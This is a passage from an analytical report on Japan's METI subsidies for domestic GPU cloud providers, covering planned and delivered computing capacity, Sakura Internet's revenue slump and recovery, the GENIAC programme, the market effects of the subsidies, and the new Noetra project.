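The table below compares the plans with the machines the companies or METI have announced. Except for Sakura's first plan, the planned figures are the minimums implied by the awards, so the actual plans may be larger. The delivered figures are estimates based on Nvidia's ratings where the number of chips is known. Otherwise, they are the minimum METI required.

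| Recipient | Planned (EFLOPS) | Machines announced | Delivered (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakura, plan of 2023 | 2.0 | 2,000 H100s | 2.0 |
| Sakura, plan of 2024 | at least 13 | 840 H100s, 1,072 H200s and about 1,500 B200s; Rubin due in January 2027 | about 5.3 |
| SoftBank, plan of 2024 | at least 16.4 | more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs | about 9, plus any older machines under this plan |
| KDDI | at least 4 | none among METI's examples of November 2025 | 0.75 due by September 2025, unless the plan reaches 7.5 |
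| Highreso | at least 2 | H200s in Takamatsu; second Kagawa site in Ayagawa | 0.75 due by September 2025, unless the plan reaches 7.5 |
| GMO | at least 0.75 | H200s from November 2024; later B300s probably unsubsidised | 0.75 due by September 2025 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | at least 0.75 | none among METI's examples of November 2025 | 0.75 due by September 2025 |

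## Who used the computers and what the subsidies achieved

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions develops the Sarashina models, the best-documented Japanese language models trained on a subsidy recipient's own machines. It built models with about 460 billion parameters in fiscal 2024 and planned a smaller commercial model, Sarashina mini, with 70 billion. SoftBank (2025) reported these figures when it completed its Blackwell system in July 2025. The system brought SoftBank's total to more than 10,000 GPUs and 13.7 EFLOPS.

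The 460-billion-parameter models are older than the Blackwell system, so SB Intuitions must have trained them on earlier GPUs. METI's 2023 award to SoftBank, listed only as a "cloud program", may have paid for some of those GPUs. Sarashina mini has a stronger connection to the subsidies, because SoftBank gave SB Intuitions first use of the Blackwell system and intended to train several versions of the model on it.

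SoftBank used its GPUs mainly for its own models until October 2025, when it began renting some to other companies and offered start-ups free access for up to 60 days. On 30 June 2026 it announced that it was also starting to offer Sarashina from a data centre in eastern Japan through its "sovereign" cloud service, Cloud PF Type A, according to Cloud Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026). That service runs on Alloy, a cloud platform from the American company Oracle (SoftBank, 2025). SoftBank has its own software for renting out GPUs, but this service relies on an American supplier for the kind of cloud software that METI had feared Japan would lose the ability to make.

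### GENIAC and the domestic clouds

The first phase of GENIAC, from February to August 2024, paid only for computing on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Sakura had begun renting out its first H100s just a month before that phase started. From the second phase, which began in October 2024, developers could choose any provider. The programme paid two thirds of the cost for start-ups and small companies and half for large ones, and it also covered preparing training data.

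METI counted 53 projects over the first three phases but did not list the clouds they used. The rule change let domestic providers compete for this work, but it is unclear how much of it they won.

At least one such customer, the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI, chose Sakura's service for its project in the fourth phase, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. The service is "bare metal", meaning the customer rents whole physical servers. The state supports both sides of this transaction by paying half the cost of Sakura's machines and part of Sakana's computing bill.

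Other work at Sakura involved Japanese models. In April 2025 NEDO selected the company for a project to test the safety of a Japanese medical language model, according to SAKURA internet's *2025年3月期 期末 決算説明資料* (2025). A paper by Sakura's researchers at the 2026 MLSys conference covers the design of SAKURAONE, a GPU cluster that the company rents out as a supercomputer, and lessons from developing language models (SAKURA internet, 2026). The National Institute of Informatics, a state-funded research institute, ordered about 2.5 billion yen of generative AI computing in May 2026.

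The government has also begun to use Japanese models itself. It planned to test models from five Japanese companies in its internal AI system and to include Sakura's general cloud in the trial, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The trial involves running models rather than training them, and it may not use the subsidised GPUs.

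There is less evidence about the models that customers trained at KDDI, GMO and Highreso. METI's count of GENIAC projects does not list which provider each developer used.

### Sakura's slump and recovery

Sakura publishes quarterly revenue for its GPU infrastructure service, which covers whole-server rentals and SAKURAONE. The table compares this revenue with the number of subsidised chips in service.

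| Quarter | GPU infrastructure revenue (billion yen) | Company operating profit (billion yen) | Subsidised chips at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2,000 |
| July–September 2024 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 2,000 |
| October–December 2024 | 1.83 | 1.29 | 2,800 |
| January–March 2025 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 2,800 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.36 | −0.46 | about 3,900 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.46 | −0.46 | about 4,300 |
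| October–December 2025 | 1.82 | −0.20 | about 4,300 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.51 | 0.71 | about 5,400 |

Revenue halved in the spring of 2025 because a large government project ended. In April 2025 Sakura had warned of a weak first quarter, but it still forecast GPU revenue of 15.8 billion yen for the year, two and a half times the previous year's figure, because it expected customers to take up its new H200 and B200 GPUs.

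Customers did not take up Sakura's GPUs as fast as the company had expected. In July it cut its full-year forecast to 8.5 billion yen, according to FilingReader's *Sakura Internet cuts forecasts on soft AI sales* (2025), an automated summary that mistakes the figure for a half-year forecast. In SAKURA internet's *第27期中間報告書* (2025), the company blamed its half-year loss on spending ahead of growth. It said customers were using GPUs in more varied ways, and it needed a wider range of services and a stronger sales force to reach them. Its president, Tanaka Kunihiro, said in October that the B200 was hard to sell because few customers needed its performance immediately.

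In April Sakura forecast an operating profit of 3.8 billion yen for the year. By November it had cut that forecast to 350 million, according to Bridge Salon's *ブリッジレポート（3778）* (2025), and it ended the year with an operating loss of 403 million. Its GPU revenue was 8.1 billion yen, about half of what it had originally forecast.

SAKURA internet recorded 617 million yen of income from the subsidy outside its operating result. Without it, the company's ordinary profit of 105 million yen, which includes financial and other regular income, would have been a loss of about 510 million yen.

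The recovery began in February 2026, when a large Japanese company took the roughly 1,100 B200s that Sakura had just installed, on a contract until March 2028. *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地* (茶山 2026) quotes a person connected with Sakura who called it a very narrow escape. In April a national institution ordered about 3.8 billion yen of generative AI computing for delivery by March 2027, and the National Institute of Informatics placed its order in May.

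From April to June 2026, Sakura earned an operating profit of 1.23 billion yen on sales of 11.1 billion, its highest for that quarter of the year, according to Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). On 28 July, Tanaka wrote that all of the company's GPUs were in operation. He gave no utilisation rate, and a customer can rent a chip without using it constantly, but the sales figures support his account.

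Sakura also raised its forecast for the year's operating profit to 2.5 billion yen. It expected to earn 2.2 billion by September, leaving 0.3 billion for the following six months. Even with its GPUs fully rented, the company did not expect profits to stay at that spring's level.

### Too early, or ready in time?

The slump suggests that the state paid for computers before customers needed them. From April to December 2025, Sakura earned about 3.5 billion yen less from GPU infrastructure than it would have at the previous quarter's rate, even though it had added about 1,500 chips. Revenue per subsidised chip fell from about 960,000 yen in the first quarter of 2025 to about 420,000 yen in the last. These figures are rough because they may include revenue from some older machines and exclude some smaller rentals, but the fall is too large for that to explain.

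Idle time is costly for GPU operators because a GPU's rental value falls whenever a faster chip arrives. METI requires machines to stay in service for at least three years, and nine months of weak demand is a quarter of that period.

The recovery supports the opposite reading, that early capacity was available when demand came. The customer for the B200s could start using them as soon as Sakura had installed them. According to SAKURA internet's *Notice Regarding Receipt of a Large-Scale Order for Generative AI* (2026), the national institution's order included H100 and H200 clusters, so it put older chips to use as well.

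If Sakura had waited for firm demand before buying servers, its customers might have had to wait half a year or more, or gone to a foreign cloud, because servers take months to arrive. Sakura expects to wait about six months for the Rubin servers it decided to buy in July 2026. In October 2026 GMO announced an order for up to 116 B300 servers at about 26.1 billion yen, and expects the first of them in August 2027, according to Eastmoney's *云端服务需求旺 日本AI服务商GMO Internet将追加投资采购英伟达服务器* (2026).

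The evidence so far favours the second reading for the B200s, which stood idle only briefly, or not at all in the case of the February batch. It is more mixed for the H100s and H200s. The two public orders run until March 2027, shortly after the Rubin servers are due, so Sakura may soon have to find customers for its oldest and newest chips at the same time.

### What companies would have built anyway

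SAKURA internet told investors that the subsidy allowed it to buy more GPUs than it could have bought alone. The company has an interest in saying so, but its finances make the claim believable. Its planned investment of 113 billion yen is about five times its sales in the year to March 2024. Even with the state paying half, it raised about 18 billion yen by issuing new shares in June 2024.

SoftBank needed the money less. Its second award corresponds to eligible costs of at least 126 billion yen over several years, while its business for corporate customers had revenue of 260.4 billion yen in April to June 2026 alone (SoftBank (2026)). It also wanted GPUs for its own language models. SoftBank would probably have built much of its system without a subsidy, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

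GMO's October order is more than four times the eligible cost of its subsidised plan, and the cloud fund had almost no uncommitted money left. By late 2026, GMO was therefore willing to invest heavily without this subsidy. It might not have entered the market without help in 2024, when it had no GPU cloud customers and chips were scarce. The first award may have helped it learn the business.

### Customers, prices and market share

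Sakura depends heavily on a few customers. The end of one project halved its GPU revenue, and one company now rents about a third of its subsidised computing power. The two public orders of spring 2026 total 6.3 billion yen, equal to about a third of the 18.4 billion yen of GPU revenue that Sakura forecast in April for the year to March 2027. METI's 100-user requirement does little to prevent this dependence.

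Much of the demand is also publicly funded. A government project filled Sakura's machines before the slump, public institutions helped fill them afterwards, and GENIAC covers part of the computing costs of developers such as Sakana. Public orders are a reasonable use of subsidized computers, but they are weak evidence that domestic GPU clouds can survive without state support.

Prices have fallen, partly because of competition. Sakura reported that it kept cutting its prices in the year to March 2026, even as it won larger orders. Lower prices help start-ups, but it is hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from METI's rule that subsidy recipients must charge less than the market price. METI reported on capacity in November 2025 but gave no rental prices or utilisation rates, which are needed to judge whether the subsidy had reached smaller developers.

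茶山 writes that American companies still hold an overwhelming share of the wider cloud market, and a heading in the same article describes the gap with foreign providers as not narrowing. However, in March 2026 the Digital Agency formally selected Sakura as the first domestic provider of the "government cloud", the shared infrastructure for national and local government systems, according to Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider*. The other four providers are American. Sakura had held conditional approval since 2023 and had to meet the technical requirements by March 2026.

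This selection addresses METI's original concern about foreign control of public data, but it was based mainly on Sakura's general cloud software, not its GPUs. Sakura also works with foreign-owned companies, and in April 2026 it began working with Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary to offer more choice in domestic AI infrastructure.

The type of demand is changing too. IDC (2026), a market research company, forecasts that Japan will spend more on AI servers for inference than for training in 2027, and that inference will account for about 60% of the total by 2030. That could suit providers with several medium-sized clusters, because inference does not need thousands of chips working on one task. Inference also requires software that makes the chips easy to use, so Sakura has added services that let customers use finished models without renting and managing whole servers.

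### The scale of the machines

A training run of 10^25 operations is a useful yardstick, because it is the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The time a run takes depends on the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice. For Sakura's first 2,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, the calculation is:

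10^25 ÷ (2,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

The roughly 1,100 B200s that Sakura installed in February 2026 would need about 117 days, and SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs about 32. By 2025 the world's largest training runs had passed 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take the 2,000 H100s four years and SoftBank's system more than ten months. These estimates leave out breakdowns and the many smaller experiments that developers run before the main training run.

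The machines are large enough for the models that most GENIAC developers build. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which would take 18 days on the 2,000 H100s. The subsidies therefore gave Japan enough computing to train and adapt many useful models, but no single subsidised system was large enough to keep up with the leading American developers.

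### Noetra

On 30 June 2026 METI chose to fund Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Noetra is to develop AI with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, particularly "physical AI" that lets robots and other machines operate on their own. METI plans to provide about 390 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and up to about 1 trillion over five years, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The first year's funding alone is more than three times the maximum subsidies for all six GPU clouds combined. By July, 44 companies had invested in Noetra, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *〈44社が出資〉国産AI開発のソフトバンク連合｢ノエトラ｣､エヌビディアの次世代GPUを導入して大型データセンター建設* (2026).

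Noetra plans a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 140 megawatts of capacity, where it will train open models that handle text, images and other kinds of data (NVIDIA (2026)). Even if each Rubin GPU were no faster than a B200, the site would provide about 62 EFLOPS, slightly more than METI's goal for the whole country by March 2028. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in five days and one of 10^26 in about seven weeks. It would still be much smaller than the American sites of a gigawatt or more.

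Under the plan, Noetra puts the chips in one place. METI had previously divided its money among six GPU clouds, although Sakura and SoftBank received most of it. Developers cannot easily combine those clouds for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over a very fast network. METI is also now paying one company to build both the computer and the models, whereas before, the customers who rented the machines chose the models.

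The Noetra decision suggests that METI no longer expects a rental market, even a subsidised one, to produce a large national model on its own. It does not show that METI considers the GPU clouds a failure. They serve start-ups, universities and companies that need a few hundred chips, and Noetra's open models could bring them more inference work. The decision also increases Japan's reliance on SoftBank, which received the second-largest GPU cloud award and now leads the new project, and on Nvidia, which supplies the chips for both.
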